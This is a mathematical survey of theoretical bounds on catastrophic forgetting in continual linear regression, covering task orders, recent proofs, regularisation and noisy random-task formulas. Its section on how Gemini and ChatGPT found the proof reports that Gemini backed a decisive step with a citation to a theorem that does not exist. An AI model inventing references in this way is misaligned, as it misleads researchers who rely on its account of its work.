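$$z^*Mz = \langle z,q_T\rangle\langle q_T,q_{T-1}\rangle\cdots\langle q_1,z\rangle,$$

where $q_1,\dots,q_T$ are unit vectors along the successive projections of $z$. This is a product of inner products round a closed loop of $T+1$ unit vectors. The product can move round the circle only if neighbouring vectors point in different directions, and that reduces its size.

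Jeong and colleagues determine exactly which numbers can occur. They are the numbers obtained by raising every point of a filled regular polygon to the power $T+1$, where the polygon has $T+1$ corners on the unit circle, one of them at 1. The resulting region is bounded by a curve called a sinusoidal spiral and has a corner at 1 whose edges make an angle of $90° - 180°/(T+1)$ with the real axis. For two projections the angle is 30°, which agrees with the sector that *The numerical range and the spectrum of a product of two orthogonal projections* (2012) quotes from earlier work by Crouzeix.

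The corner determines the rate. When $T$ is large, a boundary point at a small distance $s$ from 1 has absolute value about $1-\pi s/T$, so

$$|z^n(1-z)| \approx s\,e^{-\pi ns/T} \le \frac{T}{\pi e n}.$$

Crouzeix's earlier estimate of the corner for general $T$ was much looser and would have given a bound exponential in $T$. With the constants from the 2023 proof, forgetting is at most about $0.4\,T^3/k$ for large $T$ and $n$. For 128 tasks, this bound falls below 1, and so becomes informative, after about 840,000 steps. The older dimension-free bound, $T^2/\sqrt k$, falls below 1 after about 268 million steps.

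### The remaining factor of T

The upper bound is now of order $T^3/k$ and the lower bound is of order $T^2/k$. Jeong and colleagues left open whether the upper bound could be reduced to order $T^2/k$.

Only the forgetting after the final cycle is uncertain. Because total progress is at most 1, the inequality $F(nT)\le\frac{T-1}{2}\Delta_n$ implies that forgetting, averaged over the ends of the first $n$ cycles, is at most $T^2/2k$. The loss is convex, so a learner that averages its parameters over those moments satisfies the same bound. It is not known whether an adversary can make the last iterate up to $T$ times worse than that average. Jeong and colleagues report that their estimate of $\|M^n(I-M)\|$ already has the right order, so any looseness in the bound probably comes from the step from that norm to forgetting. A cycle can move the parameters a long way by rotating the error vector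 while barely changing its length.

Yu and Diakonikolas returned to the problem in September 2026 for the classical Kaczmarz method, in which each task has one training example. They collect the cosines between pairs of inputs in a lower-triangular matrix $L$ with ones on its diagonal. For inputs of length 1, they show that the sum of the losses after a cycle is at most $\|L-I\|^2$ times the squared error that the cycle removed. This replaces a worst-case count of tasks with a quantity computed from the data. If the initial error has length 1 and the stacked data matrix has rank $\rho$, then after $n$ cycles

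$$\sum_{m=1}^{T}\big(x_m^\top w_{nT}-y_m\big)^2 \le \frac{(\rho-1)\,\|L-I\|^2}{n}.$$

The right-hand side is zero when the inputs are all orthogonal or all parallel, and in both cases the method finishes in one cycle. Otherwise $\|L-I\|^2$ is at most the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs, which cannot exceed $T(T-1)/2$. Dividing by $T$ gives a forgetting bound of $(\rho-1)T^2/2k$. The rank can be as high as $T$, so in the worst case the bound is again of order $T^3/k$.

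The factor $\rho-1$ comes from the same sum over starting directions that produced $d-r$ in the 2022 bound, and it is absent from the corresponding bound for the average over cycles. Yu and Diakonikolas show that their last-iterate bound is tight up to a constant, but they do so on small examples of rank 2 and 3, where $\rho-1$ is only 1 or 2. The factor-$T$ gap therefore appears to be still open, even with one example per task.

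One of those examples shows that the similarity between pairs of tasks, measured by angle, is not enough to predict forgetting once there are three tasks. It has three inputs in three dimensions, and every pair of solution planes meets at an angle between 60° and 68°. By the two-task formula, forgetting would decay exponentially for any two of these tasks alone. With all three, the worst-case forgetting is at least $1/(16k)$, because the inputs almost lie in one plane.

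### Partial fitting and conflicting tasks

The bounds so far assume that the learner fits every task exactly and that one solution fits them all. In *Last Iterate Convergence of Incremental Methods as a Model of Forgetting*, Cai and Diakonikolas (2025) drop both assumptions. At each step, their learner minimises the current task's loss plus a penalty $\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2/(2\eta)$ for moving away from the previous parameters. They bound *excess* forgetting, which is the final model's average loss minus the lowest average loss that any parameters achieve.

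Let $D$ be the distance from the starting point to the best parameters, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared gradient of the task losses at those parameters, which measures how strongly the tasks conflict. If the losses are convex and their gradients change at a rate of at most $L$ (now a number, not the matrix above), a suitable $\eta$ keeps excess forgetting after $n$ cycles within a constant factor of

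$$\frac{L^{1/3}\sigma^{2/3}D^{4/3}(1+\log n)^{1/3}}{n^{2/3}} + \frac{LD^2\sqrt{\log n}}{n}.$$

Earlier guarantees for such methods covered an average of the iterates, whereas the model in use is normally the last one.

When the tasks share a solution, $\sigma$ is zero and only the second term remains. It is of order $T\sqrt{\log n}/k$, which is lower than the $T^2/(24ek)$ that exact fitting reaches on the worst collections when there are many tasks. Fitting each task only partially therefore provably reduces worst-case forgetting in a cycle. However, $\eta$ has to be below about $1/(TL)$, so the learner adapts very little to the current task.

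When tasks conflict, no fixed penalty prevents catastrophic forgetting in every case. Suppose the model has one parameter, task 1 has loss $\tfrac12w^2$, task 2 has loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, and $\eta = 1$. Each step moves the parameter halfway to the current task's minimiser, and its value at the end of each cycle converges to 2/3, although the best compromise is 1/2. Further cycles never remove this bias towards the most recent task, and moving the minimisers apart makes the excess loss arbitrarily large. Cai and Diakonikolas prove that for every fixed $\eta$ there is a collection of tasks with this problem, so forgetting is catastrophic unless the penalty grows stronger as the required accuracy increases.

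### When a cycle beats a random order

Cyclic Kaczmarz has long been used in practice, including in the first medical scanner, and Yu and Diakonikolas identify conditions under which it converges faster than random sampling. The simplest case has two tasks with one example each, whose solution lines meet at angle $\theta$, and starts on task 2's line. After $n$ cycles, the squared error relative to its initial value is $\cos^{4n}\theta$. A random order repeats the previous task half the time, which leaves the error unchanged, so the expected relative squared error after the same number of steps is $\big(\tfrac{1+\cos^2\theta}{2}\big)^{2n}$. At 45°, the relative squared error after ten steps is 0.001 for the cyclic order, compared with an expected 0.056 for the random order.

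For more tasks, their condition requires $\|L-I\|^2$ to be small, which holds when the inputs are close to orthogonal. With many linearly independent inputs, it is enough that the squared cosines over all pairs sum to less than about 0.16. This is demanding, since 100 inputs in independent random directions would typically need more than 30,000 dimensions to stay below that threshold. The comparison also concerns the distance to $w^\star$ from an unfavourable starting direction and does not rank the two orders by forgetting.

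The result reverses for a fan of solution lines, where a random order can shrink the error far faster than a cycle. A cycle that sweeps slowly across the fan turns the error by at most $2t$ per step, while a random order jumps between distant lines and has an average squared turn of about $T^2t^2/6$. For a narrow fan of $T = 128$ lines, that average is nearly 700 times the cycle's largest squared turn, $4t^2$.

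Evron and colleagues simulated an adversarial collection of 128 rank-one tasks in two dimensions, chosen so that cyclic forgetting meets the lower bound. They ran the cyclic order once, because it is deterministic, and averaged the random order over five seeds. Forgetting rose and fell as the learner passed through the cycle, and was lower in the random order. Their theory predicts a wide gap in this setting, where the lower bound for the cyclic order is about $251/k$ and the upper bound for random orders is $9/k$. The simulation is weak evidence about ordinary tasks, because the collection was designed to cause high forgetting in the cyclic order. It also doesn't show whether it would be enough to shuffle the tasks once and then repeat that order. Jeong and colleagues ask whether such a cycle would improve on their own bound, perhaps with a weak dependence on the dimension.

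## Tasks drawn in random order

When the task at each step is drawn independently at random, worst-case expected forgetting falls at the rate $1/k$ in the number of steps $k$, regardless of the number of tasks or parameters. The first bound for this order, from 2022, grew with the number of parameters, and it took four years to remove that dependence without slowing the rate. Losses in this section include the factor of ½.

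### One task as one gradient step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one loss at random at each step and moves the parameters a short way down its gradient. A continual learner that trains on each task to convergence seems to do something quite different, since it may take thousands of gradient steps before the task changes. Evron and colleagues showed in 2025 that all the training on one task equals a single gradient step, of size 1, on a modified loss:

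$$f_m(w) = \tfrac12\big\|X_m^+(X_m w - y_m)\big\|^2.$$

For jointly realizable tasks, this is half the squared distance from $w$ to the nearest parameters that fit task $m$. Its gradient is $X_m^+(X_m w - y_m)$, and subtracting it from $w$ gives the projection update derived earlier.

The modified and original losses differ in how steeply they rise. Suppose a task constrains one direction with singular value 1 and another with singular value 0.01. The original loss has curvature 1 in the first direction and 0.0001 in the second, so ordinary gradient descent needs tens of thousands of steps to fit the second. The modified loss has curvature 1 in both, so one step fits both. If a task has a single example of length 1, the two losses are the same. In the toy detector, one ordinary gradient step of size 1 on country B moves the parameters from zero to (0.48, 0.36, 0), the same point that full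 training on B reaches.

The modified loss $f_m$ has curvature at most 1. When tasks are drawn at random with replacement, the learner runs SGD on the average modified loss $\bar f = \frac1T\sum_m f_m$. The original loss is at most $R^2 f_m$, so multiplying a bound on $\bar f$ at the final parameters by $R^2$ gives a bound on the training loss.

### Why the last iterate was hard

A bound on the average over all steps takes three lines. Each projection shortens the squared error by the squared length of the step, and the expected squared length of the next step is $2\bar f(w_t)$, so

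$$\mathbb{E}\|e_t\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|e_{t+1}\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\bar f(w_t).$$

When we sum over $k$ steps, the left-hand side telescopes to at most $\|w^\star\|^2$. The average of $\bar f$ over the first $k$ iterates is therefore at most $\|w^\star\|^2/2k$ in expectation. By convexity, the same bound holds for the averaged parameters. Dereziński and Dong (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* that it also holds for a learner that stops at one of those iterates chosen uniformly at random.

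A continual learner normally keeps its latest parameters, and the telescoping sum does not rule out a late rise in the loss. The loss can indeed rise. Suppose 99 of 100 tasks share one solution line, which contains the starting point, and the remaining task's line crosses it at 45°, at distance 1 from the starting point. The average squared distance to the tasks' solutions starts at 0.005. With probability 1/100, the first draw is the remaining task, which moves the parameters far from the line shared by the other 99. The expected average squared distance therefore rises to 0.0074 after one step, then slowly falls.

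Smaller steps are easier to analyse because each draw disturbs the parameters less. With a step size $\eta$ of order $1/\log k$, researchers already had a last-iterate bound of order $\log k/k$. But training to convergence fixes $\eta$ at 1, where many standard arguments for SGD give no bound because they divide by $1-\eta$. Evron and colleagues reworked one to divide by $2-\eta$, then related the last loss to the average loss, which introduced a factor that grows with $k$. Their bound decays as $k^{-(1-\eta/2)^2}$, which is only $k^{-1/4}$ at $\eta=1$. A few months later, Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, removed the square from the exponent, improving the rate to $k^{-1/2}$. Their proof also covers convex losses that are not quadratic.

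### From $(d-r)/k$ to $1/k$

| Date | Source | Rate | Power of $k$ alone at $k=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Evron and colleagues | $(d-r)/k$ | 0.0001, times $d-r$ |
| 2025 | Evron and colleagues | $k^{-1/4}$ | 0.1 |
| 2025 | Attia and colleagues | $k^{-1/2}$ | 0.01 |
| April 2026 | Dereziński and Dong | $k^{-3/4}$ | 0.001 |
| June 2026 | Dereziński and Dong | $1/k$ | 0.0001 |

Here $r$ is the average rank of the tasks' data matrices. If a model's parameter count exceeds $r$ by a million, the 2022 bound at 10,000 steps is of order 100. This is useless because forgetting cannot exceed ½ when $R$ and $\|w^\star\|$ are 1.

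The last column leaves out the constants, some of which are large. The 2025 bound on forgetting is about $5/k^{1/4}$, which is about 0.5 at 10,000 steps. The April 2026 proof has a constant of about 500 for an exponent of exactly 3/4, so at 10,000 steps it bounds the average squared distance by about 0.5, and that distance can never exceed 1. Neither result guarantees much for a run of that length. The June bound has a constant of 3 on the same scale, which gives 0.0003 at 10,000 steps.

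The April result is slightly stronger than the table shows, with an exponent of 0.751. Dereziński and Dong obtained it by tracking from one step to the next a matrix that bounds the expected loss. At each step they replaced a term that depends on how the tasks relate to one another with its largest possible value, which reduced the problem to a recursion for the eigenvalues of one matrix. They also built examples on which the recursion decays no faster than $k^{-0.753}$, so the method could not reach $1/k$.

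No bound can decay faster than $1/k$. Take two tasks whose solution lines cross at angle $\theta$, with the initial error along the first line and of length 1. Each draw switches tasks with probability ½, and each switch multiplies the squared error by $\cos^2\theta$. If every nonzero singular value is 1, the expected training loss after $k$ steps is

$$\tfrac14\sin^2\theta\,\Big(1-\tfrac12\sin^2\theta\Big)^k,$$

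which is largest when $\sin^2\theta = 2/(k+1)$. It is then about $1/(2ek)$, or $0.18/k$. The June upper bound on the same quantity is $1.5/(k+1)$, so only a factor of about eight separates them. Copying the two tasks extends the example to larger collections, as Evron and colleagues note.

### The June 2026 proof

The proof works with a map that turns one symmetric matrix into another:

$$\Phi(A) = \frac1T\sum_{m=1}^T P_m A P_m.$$

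Recall that $P_m$ is the projection that learning task $m$ applies to the error. If $\Phi^k$ means applying the map $k$ times, then $\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2 = w^{\star\top}\Phi^k(I)\,w^\star$, because each application averages over one random draw. The expected progress of the next step is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2-\mathbb{E}\|e_{k+1}\|^2 = w^{\star\top}\big(\Phi^k-\Phi^{k+1}\big)(I)\,w^\star.$$

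This equals $2\,\mathbb{E}\bar f(w_k)$, so the last iterate's loss is small if the next step is bound to make little progress.

If $\Phi$ were a number $y$ between 0 and 1, the rest would be easy. The terms $y^t(1-y)$ decrease with $t$ and add up to at most 1, so the term at $t=k$ is at most $1/(k+1)$. Evron and colleagues had applied a version of this argument to the actual map in 2025. The eigenvalues of $\Phi$ lie between 0 and 1, but that controls the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The identity matrix has Frobenius norm $\sqrt d$ even though it stretches no vector. Working in this norm gave them a bound of $\sqrt{d-r}/k$, which has the right power of $k$ but also a factor that grows with the model's size.

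Dereziński and Dong bound the operator norm instead, which is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. Their theorem is

$$\big\|\Phi^k-\Phi^{k+1}\big\| \le \frac{3}{k+1},$$

where the norm on the left measures how much the map can enlarge a matrix's operator norm. Forgetting needs only the case in which $\Phi$ acts on the identity, and there the proof can follow the learner's error vector. Let $\|w^\star\|=1$, number the projections by the step at which they occur, and let $W = P_{k+1}\cdots P_1$ be the product for a run of $k+1$ steps.

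**Leave one task out.** Let $O_t$ be the same product without $P_t$. It describes a learner that skipped step $t$ and otherwise saw the same tasks. The remaining $k$ tasks are still independent uniform draws, so $\mathbb{E}\|O_te_0\|^2$ equals $\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2$ whichever step the learner skips. Averaging over all possible skips gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2-\mathbb{E}\|e_{k+1}\|^2 = \frac{1}{k+1}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{k+1}\big(\|O_te_0\|^2-\|We_0\|^2\big).$$

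The factor $1/(k+1)$ already gives the desired rate, so we only need to show that the sum is at most 3, however many terms it has. This bound holds for every sequence of tasks, so proving it requires no further use of randomness.

**Split each term.** Write $A_t = O_t-W$ for the effect of skipping step $t$. Expanding the square turns the sum into

$$2\Big\langle We_0,\ \sum_t A_te_0\Big\rangle+\sum_t\|A_te_0\|^2.$$

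**Bound the first-order part.** The triangle inequality would only bound $\sum_t A_t$ by $k+1$. To do better, replace each projection with $P_t+z(I-P_t)$, where $z$ is a complex number, and let $F(z)$ be the product of these factors. At $z=0$ the product is $W$, and at $z=1$ it is the identity. By the product rule,

$$F'(0)=\sum_{t=1}^{k+1}P_{k+1}\cdots P_{t+1}(I-P_t)P_{t-1}\cdots P_1=\sum_{t=1}^{k+1} A_t.$$

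Each factor has eigenvalues 1 and $z$, so for $|z|\le1$ no factor lengthens a vector, and neither does $F(z)$. By Cauchy's estimate, if a complex-differentiable function is at most 1 in absolute value on the unit circle, its derivative at the centre is at most 1 in absolute value. (This fails for real functions, since $\sin(1000x)$ stays between −1 and 1 but has slope 1,000 at zero.) Applying the estimate to $u^*F(z)v$ for arbitrary unit vectors $u$ and $v$ gives $\|\sum_tA_t\|\le1$. The first-order part is therefore at most 2.

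**Bound the second-order part.** Skipping step $t$ shifts the parameters by the length of that step, and later projections cannot lengthen the shift. Hence

$$\|A_te_0\|^2\le\|(I-P_t)e_{t-1}\|^2=\|e_{t-1}\|^2-\|e_t\|^2.$$

Adding these up telescopes to at most 1. The whole sum is at most $2+1=3$, which proves the bound.

For the original losses it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(w_k)\le\frac{3R^2\|w^\star\|^2}{2(k+1)},$$

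where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average training loss over all $T$ tasks. The theorem does not require projections. Any independent random symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 will do, provided that they all have the same distribution. It therefore also settled a question that Berthier, Bach and Gaillard had raised in 2020 about the last iterate of SGD in noiseless regression.

### From training loss to forgetting

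Training loss is the average over all $T$ tasks, whereas forgetting covers only the tasks the learner has drawn, and the final parameters depend on those tasks.

A 2025 lemma by Evron and colleagues deals with this by skipping one step, too. To bound the final loss on the task from step $t$, compare the learner with one that skipped that step. For the second learner the task is a fresh draw, so its expected loss there is the training loss after $k-1$ steps. The two learners' final parameters differ by at most the length of step $t$, and the squared step lengths add up to at most $\|w^\star\|^2$. Since $(a+b)^2\le2a^2+2b^2$,

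$$\mathbb{E}F(k)\le2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(w_{k-1})+\frac{R^2\|w^\star\|^2}{k}.$$

Putting the June bound into this inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}F(k)\le\frac{4R^2\|w^\star\|^2}{k}.$$

With $R$ and $\|w^\star\|$ equal to 1, expected forgetting is at most 0.004 after 1,000 steps and 0.0004 after 10,000. The bound becomes informative after eight steps.

### How Gemini and ChatGPT found the proof

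For the April result, Dereziński and Dong reduced the problem by hand to an inequality about sums of powers, which ChatGPT Pro proved for exponent 3/4 after several rounds of correction. That exponent was almost the best the inequality allowed, so the reduction itself was limiting the result. They therefore gave the original question to two newer models and asked for either a proof or a family of counterexamples.

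ChatGPT Pro 5.5 ran for 93 minutes and returned the answer that the problem appeared to be open. Gemini Deep Think 3.1 ran for several hours and output a claimed proof of the $1/k$ bound. It rewrote the problem in terms of $\Phi^k-\Phi^{k+1}$ and identified this as a type of expression studied in functional analysis. But it supported the decisive inequality only with a citation, and when the two mathematicians asked for the theorem, it gave one that does not exist. The next reference it gave covered similar bounds, but not in the norm that the problem needs.

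Dereziński and Dong wrote up Gemini's reformulation and gave it to ChatGPT, which tested the conjectured inequality numerically, reported that it did not follow from the references, and then proved it. The leave-one-out identity and the use of Cauchy's estimate come from that proof, which Dereziński and Dong checked and rewrote for clarity. In later sessions ChatGPT sometimes proved the result without Gemini's hint, though they could not rule out that it had retained something from earlier chats. They think human researchers would very likely have found the argument given enough time, because it is fairly elementary.

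### A second proof

In October 2026, Schliserman and Koren published a different proof that also works for non-quadratic convex losses. Earlier arguments compared the last iterate with a number of past iterates that grew as a power of $k$, and the errors accumulated. The new proof compares the last iterate with averages over the last 2, 4, 8, etc. steps, so it needs only 12 comparisons for $k=10{,}000$.

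Let $\sigma_t$ be the root-mean-square size of the gradient at step $t$. To compare its values $h$ steps apart, the proof deletes a block of $h$ consecutive updates from the run. The shortened run has the same distribution as the original run $h$ steps earlier. After the gap, both runs train on the same tasks, and a gradient step on a shared task never increases the distance between two parameter vectors. The two runs therefore have similar gradients from then on, unless the deleted block had moved the parameters far. The expected squared distance that a block covers grows at most in proportion to $h$, so every comparison introduces about the same error after scaling by $h$. With logarithmically many comparisons, the proof gives a final loss of order $\log^3 k/k$ for any constant step size below $2/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the largest curvature of the individual losses. It is not known whether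 the logarithms are necessary.

For linear regression they are not. Here Schliserman and Koren delete a single update at every possible position and add up the effects, which leads back to $\sum_tA_te_0$. They bound this sum without complex numbers. Take any unit vector $v$ and carry it backwards through the run, so that $v_{k+1}=v$ and $v_{t-1}=P_tv_t$. Then

$$\Big\langle v,\sum_tA_te_0\Big\rangle=\sum_t\big\langle(I-P_t)v_t,\ (I-P_t)e_{t-1}\big\rangle.$$

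By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt{\sum_t\|(I-P_t)v_t\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t\|(I-P_t)e_{t-1}\|^2}$. Both sums telescope, one backwards and one forwards, and neither exceeds 1. This argument replaces the least familiar step of the June proof with one that needs only undergraduate linear algebra.

Their forgetting bound, $10R^2\|w^\star\|^2/k$, has a constant larger than 4 because their estimate of the total squared step length covers every permitted step size. When each task is fitted exactly, the Pythagorean theorem bounds that total by $\|w^\star\|^2$, and their argument then gives $3R^2\|w^\star\|^2/k$. The main gain from the October proof is that it also covers projections onto general convex sets, which model classification, up to logarithmic factors.

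### Shuffling the tasks once

Drawing tasks at random with replacement might prevent forgetting in two ways. Chance breaks up bad sequences, and repetition lets the learner revisit old tasks. To separate these effects, Evron and colleagues studied a single shuffled pass, seeing each task once. In 2025 they gave the first bound for this order, showing that expected forgetting after all $T$ tasks is at most on the order of $\min(T^{-1/4}, (d-r)/T)$. Attia and colleagues improved the dimension-free term from $T^{-1/4}$ to $T^{-1/2}$.

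The leave-one-out argument improves it again, although both 2026 papers state their theorems for independent draws. The argument uses the random order only to ensure that deleting one task from a run of $k+1$ leaves a sequence distributed like a run of $k$. A shuffled order also has this property, because deleting any entry from the first $k+1$ tasks of a random permutation leaves a uniformly random sequence of $k$ distinct tasks. The bounds on the first-order and second-order parts hold for every sequence. The expected progress at step $k$ is therefore at most $3\|w^\star\|^2/k$, as before.

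Evron and colleagues' lemma also has a version for shuffled orders, which uses the loss on the next unseen task instead of the training loss. Together, the two versions give $\mathbb{E}F(k)\le4R^2\|w^\star\|^2/k$ for every $k\le T$, the same bound as for sampling with replacement. The two-task example, copied $T/2$ times and shuffled, has forgetting of order $1/T$, so this rate cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

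The collection of 100 tasks that produced forgetting of 0.78 in its worst order has a bound of 0.08 when the order is shuffled. Both figures omit the factor of ½. An engineer who could shuffle the countries on the detector's route would have this guarantee without revisiting any. In practice, geography and seasons tend to fix the route, and then the guarantee does not apply.

The argument works only for the first pass through the tasks. If the learner goes through them a second time, deleting one step leaves a sequence in which one task appears once and the others twice, which a shorter run would not produce. Jeong and colleagues asked whether shuffling once and then repeating that order improves on the worst cycle, and answering this requires a different argument. Evron and colleagues cite experiments in which this scheme worked as well as independent draws.

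The bounds also do not show whether shuffling the tasks is better than drawing them independently. Recht and Ré proposed a matrix inequality in 2012 that would have favoured shuffling, but Lai and Lim showed in 2020 that it does not hold in general.

### Choosing the most dissimilar task

The greedy order that Tsipory and colleagues studied makes the most progress possible at each step, but this does not ensure that it beats a random order in the worst case. It can fail catastrophically on a single pass, and with repetition its guarantee is only of order $k^{-1/3}$.

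When greedy and random orders were compared in 2025, the best rate for random orders was $k^{-1/2}$, so the guarantees were fairly close. At $k=10{,}000$, the powers of $k$ were 0.046 for greedy orders and 0.01 for random orders. The power for random orders is now 0.0001. The rate for greedy orders with repetition may well be improvable, because the obstacle is again the last iterate. The squared distances to the furthest task add up to at most $\|w^\star\|^2$ over the run, so the average squared distance to the tasks is at most $\|w^\star\|^2/k$ at some step, but not necessarily the last.

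The leave-one-out argument does not work for a greedy order, because each choice depends on all the earlier ones and a learner that skipped a step would choose different tasks afterwards. An adversary who knows the greedy rule can also work out the whole sequence in advance, which is impossible when tasks are drawn at random.

A greedy learner must also measure its distance to every candidate task before choosing one, which requires access to the data for all of them. Most continual learners don't have that access, and a learner that did could train on all the tasks together.

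### Is regularisation still needed?

A year before the June proof, Levinstein and colleagues reached the $1/k$ rate in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, but for two modified learners. One adds a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2$ for moving away from the previous parameters, and the other limits the number of gradient steps per task. They proved a rate of $\log k/k$ with fixed regularisation and $1/k$ with regularisation that increases over the run.

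The penalty helps the analysis by shortening the step. In a direction where the task has singular value $\sigma$, exact fitting removes all of the error, while the penalised learner removes only a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=R^2\log k$, this fraction is at most $1/(1+\log k)$, or about 10% for $k=10{,}000$, so the older last-iterate bounds for small step sizes apply.

The June theorem shows that fitting each task exactly also achieves the optimal rate, so no regularisation is needed to reach it when tasks are noiseless, jointly realizable and drawn in random order. The earlier bounds for plain training, $k^{-1/4}$ and then $k^{-1/2}$, were loose, and their slower rates did not mean that exact fitting made forgetting worse.

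The same theorem also simplifies the picture for regularised learners, because a penalised update multiplies the error by a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Carrying the calculation through for a constant $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(w_k)\le\frac{3\|w^\star\|^2}{2(k+1)}\Big(R^2+\frac{\lambda^2}{R^2+2\lambda}\Big).$$

A fixed penalty achieves a $1/k$ rate without an increasing schedule. The bound is lowest at $\lambda=0$, a third higher at $\lambda=R^2$, and more than five times as high at $\lambda=R^2\log k$ when $k=10{,}000$. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the penalty is harmful.

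With tasks in random order, the calculation gives the same worst-case bound, $3R^2\|w^\star\|^2/(2(k+1))$, whether the learner fits each task exactly or takes any fixed number of gradient steps of size $1/R^2$, even one. The choice between them therefore has to depend on other considerations. For example, partial fitting provably lowers the worst case when many tasks repeat in a cyclic order, and exact fitting would copy label noise into the parameters.

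## Noise, unseen data and regularisation in linear models

Exact fitting copies label noise into the parameters, and this noise does not average out over later tasks. Suppose a model has one parameter, whose true value is 1, and each task supplies one example with input 1 and a label equal to 1 plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Exact fitting sets the parameter to the latest label, so the expected squared error is $\sigma^2$ after one task and still $\sigma^2$ after a thousand. Averaging the thousand labels would reduce the expected squared error to $\sigma^2/1000$.

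Joint realizability does not hold when the data are noisy, or when tasks have different true parameters, so most of the guarantees for cyclic and random orders do not apply. Training loss is also a poor target, because a model can bring it to zero on the current task by memorising noise, so the aim becomes low expected error on new data.

That requires assumptions about where the data come from. Most of the results below average over random inputs, and others assume that the tasks' covariance matrices have the same principal directions. Unlike the earlier bounds, these results don't hold for every collection of tasks, but several of them are exact. In what follows, $w_i^\star$ is the true parameter vector that generated task $i$'s labels before noise was added, $n$ is the number of examples per task, and $\phi = n/d$. The learner sees each task once.

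### An exact formula for random tasks

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, give each task $i$ its own true parameters $w_i^\star$. They assume independent standard Gaussian inputs, Gaussian label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and at least $n+2$ parameters. The learner starts at zero and fits each task exactly. Excluding test-label noise, the expected squared error on new examples from task $i$ is $\mathcal{L}_i(w) = \|w-w_i^\star\|^2$ for these inputs.

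Their formulas follow from one recursion. Training on task $t$ changes the parameters only within the row space of $X_t$, which has $n$ dimensions and a random orientation. On average, it contains a share $\phi$ of the squared length of any fixed vector. With $q = 1-\phi$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}_i(w_t) = q\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}_i(w_{t-1}) + \phi\,\|w_t^\star-w_i^\star\|^2 + \frac{n\sigma^2}{d-n-1}.$$

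Training on the current task leaves a share $q$ of the old error, moves the parameters towards that task's true parameters, and adds a fixed amount of error from label noise. This added error is very large when $d$ barely exceeds $n$, because fitting noise with few spare parameters requires large weights.

Applying the recursion $T$ times and averaging over the tasks gives the generalisation error

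$$\mathbb{E}\,G_T = \frac{q^T}{T}\sum_{i=1}^T\|w_i^\star\|^2 + \frac{\phi}{T}\sum_{i=1}^T q^{T-i}\sum_{m=1}^T\|w_m^\star-w_i^\star\|^2 + \frac{d\sigma^2}{d-n-1}\,(1-q^T).$$

The first term is what remains of the initial error, the second is the error caused by differences between tasks, and the third is accumulated noise. Recent tasks have the most weight in the second term, so if all the true parameter vectors have the same length, the best order puts the most unusual task first and the most typical one last.

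Lin and colleagues measure forgetting as the average rise in $\mathcal{L}_i$ on the $T-1$ earlier tasks since each was current:

$$\mathbb{E}\,F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big[-(q^i-q^T)\|w_i^\star\|^2 + \sum_{j>i}c_{ij}\|w_i^\star-w_j^\star\|^2 + \frac{d\sigma^2}{d-n-1}(q^i-q^T)\Big],$$

where $c_{ij} = \phi\,(q^{T-j}+q^{T-i}-q^{j-i})$. The first term is negative, because later tasks continue to remove the error left over from starting at zero. If the tasks are similar and the noise is low, this outweighs the rest and forgetting is negative, which is impossible when forgetting means training loss after a perfect fit.

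Suppose two tasks each have 100 examples, noise variance 0.1 and a true parameter vector of length 1. The two vectors are either the same or orthogonal. An untrained model, with all parameters at zero, has an error of 1.

| Parameters | Forgetting, same truth | Error, same truth | Forgetting, orthogonal truths | Error, orthogonal truths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.02 | 1.22 | 1.84 | 2.21 |
| 200 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
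| 10,000 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

With 10,000 parameters, the model forgets almost nothing because it learns very little. A hundred random examples constrain only 1% of the directions, so the parameters stay close to zero. In this data model, vanishing forgetting therefore comes with the error of an untrained model, although Lin and colleagues present it as a benefit of overparameterisation. In *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, Goldfarb and Hand (2025) prove a more useful result for two tasks related by a random transformation. In their setting, a sufficiently overparameterised model still has low error on the first task after training on both.

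When $n \ge d+2$, each task determines all the parameters, and expected forgetting is the average of $\|w_T^\star-w_i^\star\|^2$ over the earlier tasks. Noise raises the error but does not affect expected forgetting.

The coefficient $c_{ij}$ can be negative because of the term $-q^{j-i}$, so making two tasks less alike can reduce forgetting. If task 1 differs from task 2, the model is already worse at task 2 right after learning it and has less performance to lose later. With four tasks and $q=0.5$, $c_{12}$ is −0.06. Lin and colleagues say $c_{12}$ is negative without giving a condition, but it equals $\phi q(q^2+q-1)$, which is positive when $q$ exceeds 0.618, or about 2.6 parameters per example.

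They tested for the same effects in a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and varied how many digit classes the tasks shared. More overlap reduced forgetting with two tasks, but with four tasks, more overlap between the first two increased it, as the formula allows. Alternating between two kinds of task gave the least forgetting, which matches the formula's optimum for four and six tasks. Each result is an average of only three runs. Based on the recursion, they also gave recent related tasks more weight in an existing method called TRGP, which raised its accuracy on a sequence of CIFAR-100 image tasks from 74.5% to 75.3%. *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning* (2024) extends exact formulas for overparameterised linear models to learners that store old examples.

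### Similarity and overparameterisation together

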